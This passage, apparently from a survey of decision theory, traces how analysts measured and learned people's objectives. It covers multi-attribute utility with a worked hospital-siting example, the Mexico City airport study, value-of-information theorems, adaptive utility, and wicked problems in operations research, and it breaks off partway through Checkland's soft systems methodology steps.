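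More records of a person cannot reveal which action the person prefers if different preferences would produce the same records. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records of a person who prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that uses only the records recommends each action with the same probability in both worlds. The probabilities of the two preferred actions add up to at most one, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however long the records are. The paper adds that a reliable statement from the person, an intervention or a justified assumption can tell the worlds apart.

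*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies this to robots that learn from demonstrations. If a person ignores some feature of a task while demonstrating it, the feature may not matter to her, or she may not have been paying attention to it. The same ambiguity arose with the pilot who neglected his ailerons. The robot explains in ordinary language what it has inferred about her preferences, and she can correct it with further demonstrations.

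## Measuring trade-offs: multi-attribute utility, 1960s to 1976

While control theorists tried to infer people's objectives from behavior, decision analysts in the 1960s began asking people directly. They put structured questions to a decision maker, a process called elicitation, and built a utility function from the answers.

Howard Raiffa, a mathematician at Harvard, came to this work from operations research. In his memoir *Decision Analysis* (Raiffa, 2002), he recalls that his old field had offered no hint of how to identify and structure conflicting objectives. He spent the summer of 1964 at RAND, reviewing the methods behind its reports. He often found that analysts had paid too little attention to competing objectives, which led to "a misspecification of the objective function to optimize". Hitch had made much the same complaint at RAND more than ten years earlier, but his group had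 produced mostly rules about which criteria to avoid. Raiffa wanted a procedure for building a good criterion, and he set out its central conditions in a 1969 RAND report.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the new field "decision analysis" in 1966, and Raiffa independently adopted the same name. According to Smith and von Winterfeldt's *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2004), in 1968 Howard described a "decision analysis cycle" for solving problems and Raiffa published a practical textbook. Raiffa's doctoral student Ralph Keeney then did most of the work of extending the method to several objectives. Keeney and Raiffa published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* in 1976.

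In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) explained why he thought measuring preferences was worth the effort. An organization might put several years of staff time into a computer model of what each option would do, then give a report to the decision maker, who would spend perhaps a week thinking and consulting advisers before choosing. Keeney considered the measurement of preferences the weakest part of the analysis and suggested moving a few months of effort to it from the modeling. He was objecting to the same neglect that Russell later alleged, and he had a method for correcting it.

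### Can the attributes be taken one at a time?

The analyst first asks what the decision maker wants to achieve and chooses an attribute to measure each objective. For his dissertation, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He used two attributes: the percentage of requested blood that the hospital did not have, and the percentage of stocked blood that was still unused after its legal limit of 21 days. The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training, but the interview went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about consequences mattered more than a quantitative education.

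Some attributes are cruder. In a study of a school budget, the analyst and the school staff measured each of four programs by the percentage of students at or above grade level on standardized tests, so even carefully measured preferences would be preferences about test results.

Six attributes with five levels each give 15,625 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about. The analyst therefore uses two main tests to check whether the person's preferences allow the attributes to be treated separately.

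Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the rate at which a person would exchange one for the other does not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose the hospital planners consider ward noise as well as journey time and cost. The analyst asks the chair of the board how much more she would pay to cut the average journey from 20 minutes to 16 if the wards were quiet, and then if they were noisy. Her answers fit the condition if she says $50 million both times, but not if she drops to $20 million for noisy wards because she would want to keep money for soundproofing.

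An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's preferences among gambles on that attribute alone stay the same whatever the levels of the others. Suppose the hospital will cost $200 million. The analyst asks the chair what chance of 12 minutes would make a gamble between averages of 12 and 20 minutes as good as a guaranteed average of 16. If she says 50 percent, utility independence requires her to give the same answer when the cost is $300 million.

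Ordinary tastes can fail these tests. The computer science lecture *2534 Lecture 3* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a car buyer who prefers red to blue in a two-door car but blue to red in a four-door car. No score for color alone can represent this buyer's taste, so the analyst has to score color and number of doors together.

If the tests succeed, the mathematics becomes much simpler. Keeney's main theorem applies to three or more attributes. The analyst picks one attribute and checks that it forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others, and that it is utility independent of all the others. With six attributes this means five checks on trade-offs and one on gambles. (With only two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.) The utility function must then take one of two forms. The first is additive:

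*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *kₙuₙ*.

The second is multiplicative:

1 + *ku* = (1 + *kk*₁*u*₁)(1 + *kk*₂*u*₂) … (1 + *kkₙuₙ*).

Each *uᵢ* is a utility function for one attribute, running from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. Each *kᵢ* is a scaling constant between 0 and 1 that acts as the attribute's weight. If the scaling constants add up to 1, the additive form applies. Otherwise, the multiplicative form applies, and the extra constant *k* follows from requiring an outcome with every attribute at its best level to have a utility of 1.

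Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) points out that each assumption involves either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one, so decision makers should be able to judge whether it holds for them. Keeney thought the two forms could be good approximations even when the assumptions did not hold exactly.

### An interview about the hospital

Suppose that only journey time and cost matter, and that the chair's answers satisfy both conditions. The average journey time ranges from 12 minutes (best) to 20 minutes (worst), and the cost from $200 million (best) to $300 million (worst).

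The analyst first assesses a utility function for each attribute, using standard gambles. The chair has already said that 16 minutes is as good as an even chance of 12 or 20, so *u*₁(16) = 0.5. If she had required a 70 percent chance of 12, the utility would have been 0.7. Suppose that she cares only about the average cost. Each extra million dollars then lowers *u*₂ by the same amount, and $220 million has a utility of 0.8.

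To find the scaling constants, the analyst asks the chair to compare a hospital with a gamble. The hospital has the best journey and the worst cost, 12 minutes and $300 million. The gamble yields either a hospital that is best on both measures or one that is worst on both. The chair finds the two options equally good when the chance of the best hospital is 60 percent, so *k*₁ = 0.6. When the hospital instead has the worst journey and the best cost, she finds them equally good at 30 percent, so *k*₂ = 0.3.

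These add up to 0.9, so the multiplicative form applies. With two attributes it simplifies to

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *kk*₁*k*₂*u*₁*u*₂.

The best hospital has *u* = *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 1, which gives

*k* = (1 − 0.6 − 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.556.

A hospital with an average journey of 16 minutes and a cost of $200 million has *u*₁ = 0.5 and *u*₂ = 1. Its score is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.556 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.65.

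The last 0.05 comes from the interaction between the attributes. A positive *k* means that good results on both are worth more together than separately. The chair might think, for example, that short journeys do more good if the county has money left to staff the wards. When the scaling constants add up to more than 1, *k* is negative, and a good result on one attribute partly makes up for a bad result on the other.

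Asking the chair to choose between two lotteries can test for the interaction directly. One gives an even chance of the best hospital on both counts or the worst on both. The other gives an even chance of 12 minutes at $300 million or 20 minutes at $200 million. Both lotteries give the same chances of each time and each cost, and Boutilier's lecture shows that the additive form holds only if a person is indifferent between the two lotteries in every such pair. By the chair's utilities, the first lottery has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45, so she should prefer the first. If she chooses the second, she has to change at least one of her answers.

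Raiffa had learned to expect such conflicts between 1958 and 1961, when he and his colleagues collected probability judgments from engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford. They warned the experts that their answers would be inconsistent in places, asked each question in more than one way, and used the contradictions to make the experts think harder.

An analyst can also check a finished utility function against new choices. In a 1965 study that Keeney describes, *Telling a Computer How to Evaluate Multidimensional Situations*, Yntema and Klem interviewed twenty Air Force pilots about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibilities and amounts of remaining fuel. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared his choices with those his utility function implied, and judged the results satisfactory. They did not assume that anyone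 knew the objective beforehand, although their title fits Russell's standard model.

The three sites from the original hospital example now score as follows.

| Site | *u*₁ (journey) | *u*₂ (cost) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town center | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ring road | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Valley | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The town center wins narrowly. The analyst's last step is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the answers to see whether the winner changes. If *k*₂ stays at 0.3, the town center scores *k*₁ and the ring road scores 0.52 + 0.1*k*₁, so the ring road wins whenever *k*₁ is below about 0.578. It would have won if the chair had said 57 percent instead of 60. The valley loses to the ring road at every value of *k*₁, so the planners can drop it without settling exactly how much she values short journeys.

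### A weight needs a range

A scaling constant of 0.3 for cost is the value, to this person, of moving from the worst cost under consideration to the best while the journey stays at its worst level. It does not mean that cost has 30 percent of the total importance, and it has to change if the range of costs changes.

The simpler calculation, in which a minute counts as $10 million, shows how much this matters. Across the three sites, journeys vary by 8 minutes, worth $80 million, and costs vary by $100 million. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 80/180 = 0.44 for journeys and 100/180 = 0.56 for cost. If the town center site becomes unavailable, only the ring road and the valley remain. Between them, journeys vary by 4 minutes, worth $40 million, and costs vary by $20 million. The correct weights are then 0.67 for journeys and 0.33 for cost, even though a minute is still worth $10 million.

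An analyst who rescales the attributes but keeps the old weights gets the wrong answer. The ring road has the shorter journey but is more expensive, so it scores 0.44 and the valley scores 0.56. But if each minute saved is worth $10 million, the ring road is better, as it was before the town center was removed from the options.

A board member who says that cost is "a little more important" than journey time has not given the analyst a usable weight, because she might be thinking of $100 million, $20 million, or money in general. The gambles about whole hospitals avoid this ambiguity because each one states the best and worst levels. Other methods often did not. In *Balancing Apples and Oranges*, a review of methods for choosing sites for power plants and other large facilities, Baecher, Gros and McCusker (1975) complained that analysts often broke the rules for scaling and for handling attributes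 whose desirability depends on one another.

### Mexico City's airport

The best-known early application concerned Mexico City's airports. In 1971 Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to recommend to the president how to develop them for the rest of the century. Two officials directed the study that summer, with Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as consultants. Keeney and Raiffa's chapter *Airport Development for Mexico City* gives the consultants' total time as 50 man-days.

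The ministry wanted to close the existing airport, which the growing city had surrounded, and build a new one at Zumpango, about 40 kilometers to the north. The government could instead move some types of aircraft (domestic, international or military) and leave the others where they were. The first model compared such arrangements on six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and social disruption. The effects would build up over decades, so the analysts adapted the attributes to take account of time, as Keeney (1973) explains in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*.

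They assessed the utility function of one person, the Director of Airports. His answers determined how much money a reduction in other people's noise was worth, or how much social disruption the city should accept for shorter trips to the airport. Even a perfect measurement of his preferences would not show that they were the right ones to use. Other analysts of the period interviewed more widely. In a study of nuclear power plants on the New England coast, Jacques Gros assessed separate utility functions for environmentalists, utility companies, regulators and local groups by interviewing people who knew each group's interests. Another researcher questioned 89 clinicians and 30 parents about treatments for cleft lip and palate, and found little difference between the two groups.

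The Mexican study also showed that six attributes were too few. To examine how the government should proceed, the consultants built a second model that included political effects, prestige, overall effectiveness and the flexibility to change the policy later. Russell warns about variables that an objective omits, and the analysts found some of theirs by working with the ministry. No calculation with the first model could have revealed them, because varying its scaling constants only changes the relative weights of the six attributes already included.

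Raiffa recommended a gradual approach, improving the existing airport before making an enormous and irrevocable commitment to Zumpango. This left the government free to change course if traffic, technology or its own priorities changed. Keeney wrote in 1975 that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision was unclear.

The government expropriated land at Zumpango in 1974, but local opposition prevented construction, and President Vicente Fox's government gave up the expropriation in 2001. Meanwhile the old airport grew to handle nearly 40 million passengers a year. A later government began building a replacement at Texcoco, closer to the city. Supporters of the next government opposed the project, and Mexico canceled it in late 2018 after a referendum. Another new airport opened in 2022. The old airport's long service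 supports the advice not to close it in a hurry, but it is little evidence of the utility function's accuracy, because someone could have given the same advice just from knowing that nobody could predict air traffic for thirty years.

### If the answers are wrong

After the interview, the analyst records *k*₁ = 0.6 and treats it as a fact in the calculation. Yet the chair may have hesitated between 50 and 70 percent, and might have given another figure the next day. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) note that different elicitation techniques produce very different results for the same person, and that many people give inconsistent answers even after training. They conclude that eliciting anyone's exact utility function is "virtually impossible", and propose keeping a probability distribution over possible utility functions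 instead. AI researchers later developed this approach for machines that plan on a user's behalf.

Keeney's procedure did allow for doubt about the objective. He told analysts to vary the parameters of the utility function as well as the probabilities, and to see how expected utilities changed. Sensitivity analysis is also easier to defend than the hospital's narrow result might suggest. If the chair's true figure is 57 percent, choosing the town center is a mistake, but it lowers her utility by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommendation is easy to overturn because she considers the two sites almost equally good.

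This defense works for small errors. But if her true figure is 45 percent, the town center scores 0.45 and the ring road 0.565, so choosing the town center loses more than a tenth of the distance between the worst hospital and the best. Sensitivity analysis shows that a figure of 45 percent would change the choice, but not how likely that figure is. Without that probability, the analyst cannot calculate whether another hour of questions would be worth the chair's time. Varying one constant at a time can also miss a combination of modest errors that would change the choice.

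Raiffa remembered the statistician Leonard Savage's blunter reply to the complaint that analysts were building a logical structure on imperfect judgments: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Savage was talking about judgments in general, but his point also applies to utilities. A board that refuses to state what a minute is worth will still choose a site, and its choice will imply some value or range of values. Baecher and colleagues similarly noted that choosing an apparently objective test, such as comparing sites by monetary cost alone, is itself a judgment.

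The other main defense is that people make the decision, and the utility function only helps them. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe decision analysis as a discipline for helping people decide, and its practitioners ask whether decision makers find a model useful and, where they can tell, whether it leads to better decisions. Savage took a similar view of the underlying theory in 1954, writing that when its recommendation conflicts with a person's first impression, the person has to reflect and decide which to follow. He had done this himself when his preferences between gambles presented by the economist Maurice Allais violated the axioms. He looked at the problem another way and changed his mind.

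Baecher and colleagues limited the analyst's role still further in siting large facilities. The analyst would narrow many sites down to two or three and give politicians the predicted effects of each, without the desirability scores. The politicians would then argue about the effects and choose a site.

A chair who rejects the town center may have noticed something that the two attributes leave out, or realized that she answered a question about a gamble carelessly. Either way, the analyst can go back to the interview. This protection depends on someone reviewing the recommendation before anything irreversible happens, as Mexico's president could do with the ministry's advice. It would be much weaker if the same utility function controlled a machine that made thousands of choices a day. The formula also doesn't represent the possibility that the chair will say no, so if she does, the analyst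 has to decide what her refusal means and which number to change.

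## Paying to learn what one wants: value of information and adaptive utility, 1950s to 1987

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. By the 1960s, statisticians had the mathematics to calculate it. They had developed this mathematics for uncertainty about the world, to decide whether a survey or an experiment was worth its price, but it could also be used to decide whether another hour of questions would be worth the chair's time.

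### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose a person must pick one of several acts, and she is unsure of the utility *U*(*a*) that each act *a* would bring. If she chooses now, she picks the act with the highest expected utility, *a*\*. Alternatively, she can first see the result *e* of a free experiment. The theorem is that waiting is at least as good:

E[maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *e*)] ≥ maxₐ E(*U*(*a*)).

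Whatever the result, she can still choose *a*\*, so the best act given *e* is at least as good as *a*\* given *e*. This holds for every result, so it also holds on average. The expected utility of *a*\*, averaged over the possible results, is the expected utility it had at the start, which is the right-hand side. The left-hand side is strictly higher if some possible result would lead her to an act better than *a*\*, and otherwise the experiment is worth nothing.

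The theorem is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. But the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a manuscript note that a journal printed in 1990. Ramsey plotted a person's best expected payoff against the probability of an unknown proposition and showed that the curve bends upward. Evidence moves the probability up or down, and the average of two points on such a curve lies above the curve between them. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Savage proved a version in 1954 and found the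 result "almost obvious", because a person can always ignore what she observes.

Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer applied the idea in 1961 to the value of statistical samples. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard used it to calculate how much forecasts are worth to a firm bidding on a contract. The firm's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The firm's best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of about 0.28. A perfect forecast of its cost would add only 0.01 to that profit, but a perfect forecast of the lowest rival bid would add 0.28 because it would help the firm far more in choosing its own bid.

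### When the unknown is a taste

Good's proof does not depend on why *U*(*a*) is uncertain. He listed a set of hypotheses and gave each act a utility under each one. A hypothesis can be about the world, such as that it will rain, or about the person's tastes, such as that they like tripe.

Suppose a diner knows that the pasta is worth 0.6 to her. She has never eaten tripe, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, depending on her tastes. If she orders now, she should choose the pasta and get 0.6. If the waiter first offers her a free spoonful of tripe, she can order it if she likes it and the pasta if she doesn't, which gives

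0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The spoonful is worth 0.2. Advice from a friend who guesses her tastes correctly 80 percent of the time is worth 0.1. If he is right only 55 percent of the time, his advice is worth nothing, because she would order the pasta whatever he said.

The hospital planners can do the same calculation, with lower scores being better. If the chair is equally likely to value a minute at $4 million or $24 million, the ring road scores 284 or 604, and its average of 444 is the best of the three sites. If they ask her first, they can choose the valley at 280 when she answers $4 million and the town center at 588 when she answers $24 million, an average of 434. Her answer is therefore worth $10 million. If the two possible values were $6 million and $19 million, her answer would be worth nothing, because the ring road would be the best site either way.

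Uncertainty about tastes can also make facts worthless. Houlding's (2008) doctoral thesis in statistics, *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives an example in which one of two closed boxes holds an apple and the other a banana. A person may take one box, and gets 1 from the fruit she prefers and 0 from the other. If she knows her tastes, learning which box is which is worth 0.5. If she has no idea which fruit she prefers, it is worth nothing. Learning only her tastes is also worth nothing, but learning both her tastes and which box is which is worth 0.5. The organizations that Keeney criticized for neglecting preferences may therefore have wasted much of their modeling. Houlding also shows that in other cases the facts become more valuable as a person grows less sure of her tastes.

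### Trying things early

In 1975, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot published a theory of uncertain tastes, which they called adaptive utility. Their paper quoted Simon's remark about cheese. In a later book chapter, *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) repeated their complaint that decision theory lets people revise their probabilities in light of new information but makes no provision for revising their utilities.

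In their theory, a person's utility function contains an unknown parameter, such as the weight she gives to one attribute. She starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and chooses the option with the highest utility averaged over that distribution. After each experience, she updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem. Noticing that a meal was better or worse than she expected is evidence she can use, so she need not measure her enjoyment exactly.

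For a single choice, the theory leads to the same decision as an ordinary utility function set equal to the average. In a series of choices the decisions can differ, because the person may learn something from an early choice and use it in later ones. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such exploration as an investment that yields information.

Houlding works out a simple case. Someone will eat one piece of fruit a day for *n* days. An apple is worth 1. A banana, which she has never tried, is worth 0 with probability *p* and otherwise 2, and one banana will settle the matter. Eating only apples gives *n*. Starting with a banana gives an expected

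*p*(*n* − 1) + 2(1 − *p*)*n*,

which is higher whenever *p* is less than *n*/(*n* + 1). For a single day, she should try the banana only if she has a better than even chance of liking it. With ten days ahead, she should try it even if she is 90 percent sure that she will dislike it. A bad first day costs her 1, whereas discovering that she likes bananas gains her 10.

The prospect of learning can also be a reason to delay an irreversible step. In another of Houlding's examples, the owner of an unreliable machine has three chances to replace it. Replacing it at once brings a total loss of 1.5. Keeping it brings an expected loss of 0.51 per period, but she is unsure how much the breakdowns will bother her. If she could never learn more, she should replace the machine immediately. If one period will show her whether the breakdowns are worse than she expected, she should keep it for that period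 and replace it only if they are. This lowers her expected loss from 1.5 to 1.42.

Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning can change the first choice even when the information will arrive whatever the person does. Houlding calls this a mistake. He is right if the first choice leaves all the later options open, but not if it closes some of them. Suppose option A is worth 0.6 a year, or 0.65 a year with a two-year contract. Option B is worth either 1 or 0 a year, with equal probability, and the person will find out which at the end of the first year either way. If she expected to learn nothing, she would sign the contract and get 1.3 over the two years instead of 1.2. Since she will learn, she does better to take A without the contract and switch to B if it turns out to be worth 1. She then gets 0.6 in the first year and expects 0.8 in the second, for a total of 1.4. Raiffa's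 advice not to commit to Zumpango too early also kept later options open.

Cyert and DeGroot hoped that adaptive utility would explain fashions, as well as choices like those people make in Allais's gambles, which no fixed utility function fits. Houlding doubts both explanations, because people would have to learn about their tastes merely by being offered Allais's gambles, and because fashions probably reflect changes in what people like. In his version of the theory, a person's true preferences stay fixed and only her beliefs about them change, so adaptive utility covers objectives that are hidden but not ones that have yet to form.

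### Why the idea drew little following

Houlding wrote in 2008 that the theory had received "little attention or development". One gap was in its foundations. Dividing every number in a utility function by ten leaves the preferences unchanged, but it can change which option has the highest average when that function is averaged with another. Suppose we divide by ten the diner's utilities for the case where she dislikes tripe, so that the pasta has a utility of 0.06 and the tripe still 0. The averages are now 0.33 for the pasta and 0.5 for the tripe, so she should order the tripe. We cannot tell from her choices under each set of tastes which scale is right. The hospital planners avoided the problem by counting in dollars, which assumes that a dollar matters equally to the chair whatever she thinks a minute is worth.

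Cyert and DeGroot did not discuss how to compare utilities across the possible utility functions. Boutilier later proposed assuming that every possible utility function has the same best and worst outcomes and gives them the same values. Houlding objects that this excludes a person who might turn out to prefer either apples or bananas. He would instead have her compare outcomes combined with tastes. In his medical example, a patient does not yet know how much she will mind a slow recovery. She must say what chance of a perfect result, if she minds a great deal, would be as good as a certain perfect result if she minds less. Nobody can take such a gamble, because people cannot choose their tastes, and Houlding admits that the task is "far from trivial". He also concedes that if she could answer for every combination, the theory would lose much of its purpose, since she would again have to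 know her preferences from the start.

The calculations were another obstacle, because finding the best first choice means working backward from the last one, allowing for everything that might happen and everything the person might learn about herself on the way. Cyert and DeGroot solved problems with two decisions. Houlding extended the method to any number of decisions, but kept his engineering examples to three and considered computation the greatest hindrance to practical use. The theory changes nothing in a one-off choice, so it matters only in sequences of choices, which are the hardest problems to compute.

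Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed a method that requires much less calculation. After each period, the decision maker updates each policy's score by adding the utility that policy would have earned in the events that occurred. A shopkeeper ordering perishable goods could use this method without revising her forecast of demand. Despite the paper's title, the method would not help her learn what she wants. Tesfatsion designed it for problems in which utilities are fairly easy to assess and probabilities are not.

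Market researchers tested a related idea. Houlding reports that Erdem and Keane studied the detergent purchases of 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try brands partly to learn about them fitted slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently looks best. But these shoppers were uncertain about how well the detergents worked, not about what they wanted.

This neglect supports Russell's remark that uncertainty about objectives is understudied, although the theory shows that economists and statisticians had considered it. AI researchers later used the same mathematics to choose which questions a machine should ask its user and to argue that a machine could gain by letting a person switch it off.

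### When it is better not to know

The theorem assumes that learning is free. The diner should pay for a spoonful of tripe only if it costs less than 0.2. Learning can also make an option worse, which is easy to miss. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, but not if she first reads a summary that names the villain.

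Learning must also leave the options unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry. Tasting or questioning can likewise change the preference it was meant to reveal.

The expected gain is calculated from the person's own probabilities, so she may not get it if she misjudges her source. Suppose the diner trusts a friend who is always wrong about her tastes. She will order the tripe when she dislikes it and the pasta when she would have loved the tripe, and will average 0.3, half of what she would have averaged without asking. She must also be able to trust her own later reasoning. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that a parasite in his brain will make him conclude the opposite of whatever the evidence shows, and who therefore has good reason to refuse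 the evidence.

Someone who cannot settle on a single probability may also want to avoid free information. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler gives the example of a person who puts Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. She must either pay €0.50 or take a bet that also depends on a fair coin. The bet wins €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany fails and the coin lands tails. Otherwise it loses €1. Before the toss, her chance of winning the bet is exactly one half, so the bet is worth zero and she takes it. Once she has seen the coin, whichever way it landed, her chance could be as low as 10 percent. If she judges by the worst case, the bet is now worth −€0.80, so she pays the €0.50 instead, and she would therefore rather not see the coin. The example depends on her worst-case rule, but Bradley and Steele (2016), in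 *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find that the theorem fails under the plausible existing rules for imprecise beliefs or desires.

Information can also hurt when other people respond to it. Wheeler uses a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne, which can be told as a story about a trade. Ann decides whether to trade with Ben, and Ben decides at the same time whether to offer a fair deal or try one of two tricks. Only one of the tricks will work, and each is equally likely to be that one. The table lists Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

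| | Fair deal | Trick that works | Trick that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann trades | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

If neither knows which trick works, a trick gives Ben an average of only 1.5 when Ann trades, so he offers the fair deal. Ann trades, and both get 2. Now suppose Ben learns which trick works, and Ann knows this. He would cheat her if she traded, so she stays out, and his payoff falls from 2 to 0.3.

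Learning about one's own tastes can be harmful in the same way. A buyer who discovers during a test drive that she loves the car may pay more for it if the dealer is watching. Savage pointed out that a person can ignore what she observes. Ben would gain by promising to ignore what he knows, but Ann has no reason to believe him.

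## Disputed problems: wicked problems and soft operations research, 1967 to the 1990s

Asking the hospital chair more questions would not settle what the county wants, because the valley families, the treasurer and the doctors would still disagree with her and with one another. From 1967 onward, several founders of operations research argued that the most important problems are like this, and that nobody could deal with them by optimizing a stated objective. Others, mostly in Britain, developed "soft" operations research, methods that help people with different aims discuss a problem and agree on what to do.

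### Wicked problems

*Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), an editorial in the journal *Management Science*, reported on a seminar by Horst Rittel, who taught design at Berkeley. Rittel used the phrase "wicked problem" for badly formulated social problems in which the information is confusing and the many clients and decision makers have conflicting values. Proposed solutions to such problems are often worse than the symptoms.

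C. West Churchman, a philosopher who had co-written the first operations research textbook, used the idea of wicked problems to criticize his own profession. Operations researchers, he wrote, carve off a piece of a wicked problem, solve that piece and leave the rest to a manager. He called this taming the growl, because the problem "no longer shows its teeth before it bites". He proposed that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem but not the whole is morally wrong.

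Taken literally, the principle would forbid almost all analysis. Churchman expected analysts to reply that they do only what is feasible and that they tell the manager what they have left out. He doubted that a spoken warning would be enough, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the problem is under control.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) listed ten properties of wicked problems and contrasted these problems with "tame" ones such as chess, where a player knows what counts as winning.

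Five of the properties concern goals. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and no one can list its possible solutions in advance. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Every wicked problem is a symptom of another, and people can explain it in many ways, each pointing to a different remedy. One of Rittel and Webber's examples is street crime, which people blame on too few police, too many police, too many guns, inadequate laws or a lack of opportunity. An analyst who chooses to minimize thefts per dollar spent on policing has therefore already taken a side in this dispute.

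Another three concern testing. Planners cannot tell from the problem when they have finished, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. There is no final test of a solution, because its effects continue for years and later ones may outweigh earlier ones. The Open University's systems thinking course *Managing complexity* gives the example of new roads, which attract new traffic and so may relieve congestion only for a short time. Every wicked problem is also essentially unique, which limits what planners can learn from other cities.

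The last two concern irreversibility. Every attempt counts, because planners cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily undo it. They also have "no right to be wrong", because they are responsible for what they do to people's lives, whereas scientists may propose a hypothesis that turns out to be false. Control engineers, by contrast, could try out their cost weights on a model first.

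Rittel and Webber concluded that a society with many competing publics has no indisputable public good, and that it makes no sense to talk of optimal solutions to its problems without severe qualifications. They recommended treating planning as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution.

The ten properties do not always occur together. A city can double police patrols in half its districts for six months, compare the results and withdraw the extra officers, even if residents still disagree about what policing is for. A freeway is hard to undo even if everyone agrees on its purpose. Wickedness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, and the remedy depends on what makes the problem hard. Trials help when planners do not know what will work, and delay helps when a choice is irreversible, but neither settles a dispute about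 goals. Churchman left the seminar with the impression that Rittel considered all problems wicked except those in "the arena of play", which included nursery school and academia. By that standard, routing ambulances would be a wicked problem, although dispatchers and patients largely agree on what they want.

### Ackoff's case against optimization

Russell Ackoff had even more to do with founding operations research than Churchman, his teacher and later his co-author. According to *Russell Ackoff* (Ramage and Shipp, 2020), the two men set up the world's first academic operations research group, in Cleveland in the 1950s, and Ackoff was president of the American professional society in 1956. By the late 1970s he had given up on the field, and in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) he declared American operations research dead, though not yet buried.

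Ackoff argued that managers face "messes", systems of changing problems that interact, rather than separate problems. An analyst can isolate one problem and solve it, but combining the best solutions to the separate problems does not produce the best solution for the mess. His standard example was city life, where health, crime, schooling, transport and racial tension affect one another.

This extends McKean's warning about suboptimization. In the terms of Marshall's theorem, Ackoff in effect held that one department's choices nearly always affect another's gains. The size of the effect varies. He accepted that extracting and solving one problem can improve some situations, which he called "difficulties", but he considered them exceptions.

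He also argued that optimal solutions decay as conditions change. A solution fitted closely to the old conditions may end up doing worse than the sturdier arrangement it replaced. As an invented example, suppose a firm's old delivery schedule costs $108,000 a week and an optimized one costs $100,000. If a large customer moves, the old schedule will cost $115,000 and the optimized one $130,000. The old schedule has the lower expected cost if the chance of the move is above about 35 percent.

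An analyst who included that chance in the model would keep the old schedule, so this argument counts against models that assume stable conditions, not against optimization in general. Changes in what the managers want, and events nobody thought of, are harder to include in a model.

Ackoff also criticized the pursuit of objectivity. He argued that objectivity comes from open discussion among people with many different values, not from an analyst having no values, so a lone analyst cannot achieve it.

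*The Last Mohicans of OR*, a response in the practitioners' journal *Interfaces*, described Ackoff's attack as one of the most serious and merciless challenges the field had faced. Ackoff had little lasting influence on American academics but a great deal on British ones. Two decades later, Michael Pidd, president of Britain's Operational Research Society, reviewed the prediction in *The futures of OR* (2001). He agreed that strategic messes needed new methods, but pointed to companies' large optimization models for dynamic pricing as evidence that mathematics still had a strategic role.

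Ackoff's alternative was to plan with people instead of for them. Participants describe the system they would choose today if they could replace the existing one, then look for ways to move toward it. He drew partly on a project that began in 1968 in Mantua, a poor Black neighborhood of Philadelphia, where residents directed the planning and decided how to use the university's researchers.

### Two purposes for one agency

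Peter Checkland of Lancaster University developed the best-known soft method, soft systems methodology. An analyst guides participants through five steps, often returning to earlier ones.

1. They draw a picture of the situation, showing the people involved, their tasks, and their conflicts and worries.
2. They write several "root definitions", each a concise description of a system with one purpose, seen from one point of view.
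3. For each definition, they build a model of the activities such a system would need, including a way to check whether it is succeeding.
4. They compare the models with what people actually do.
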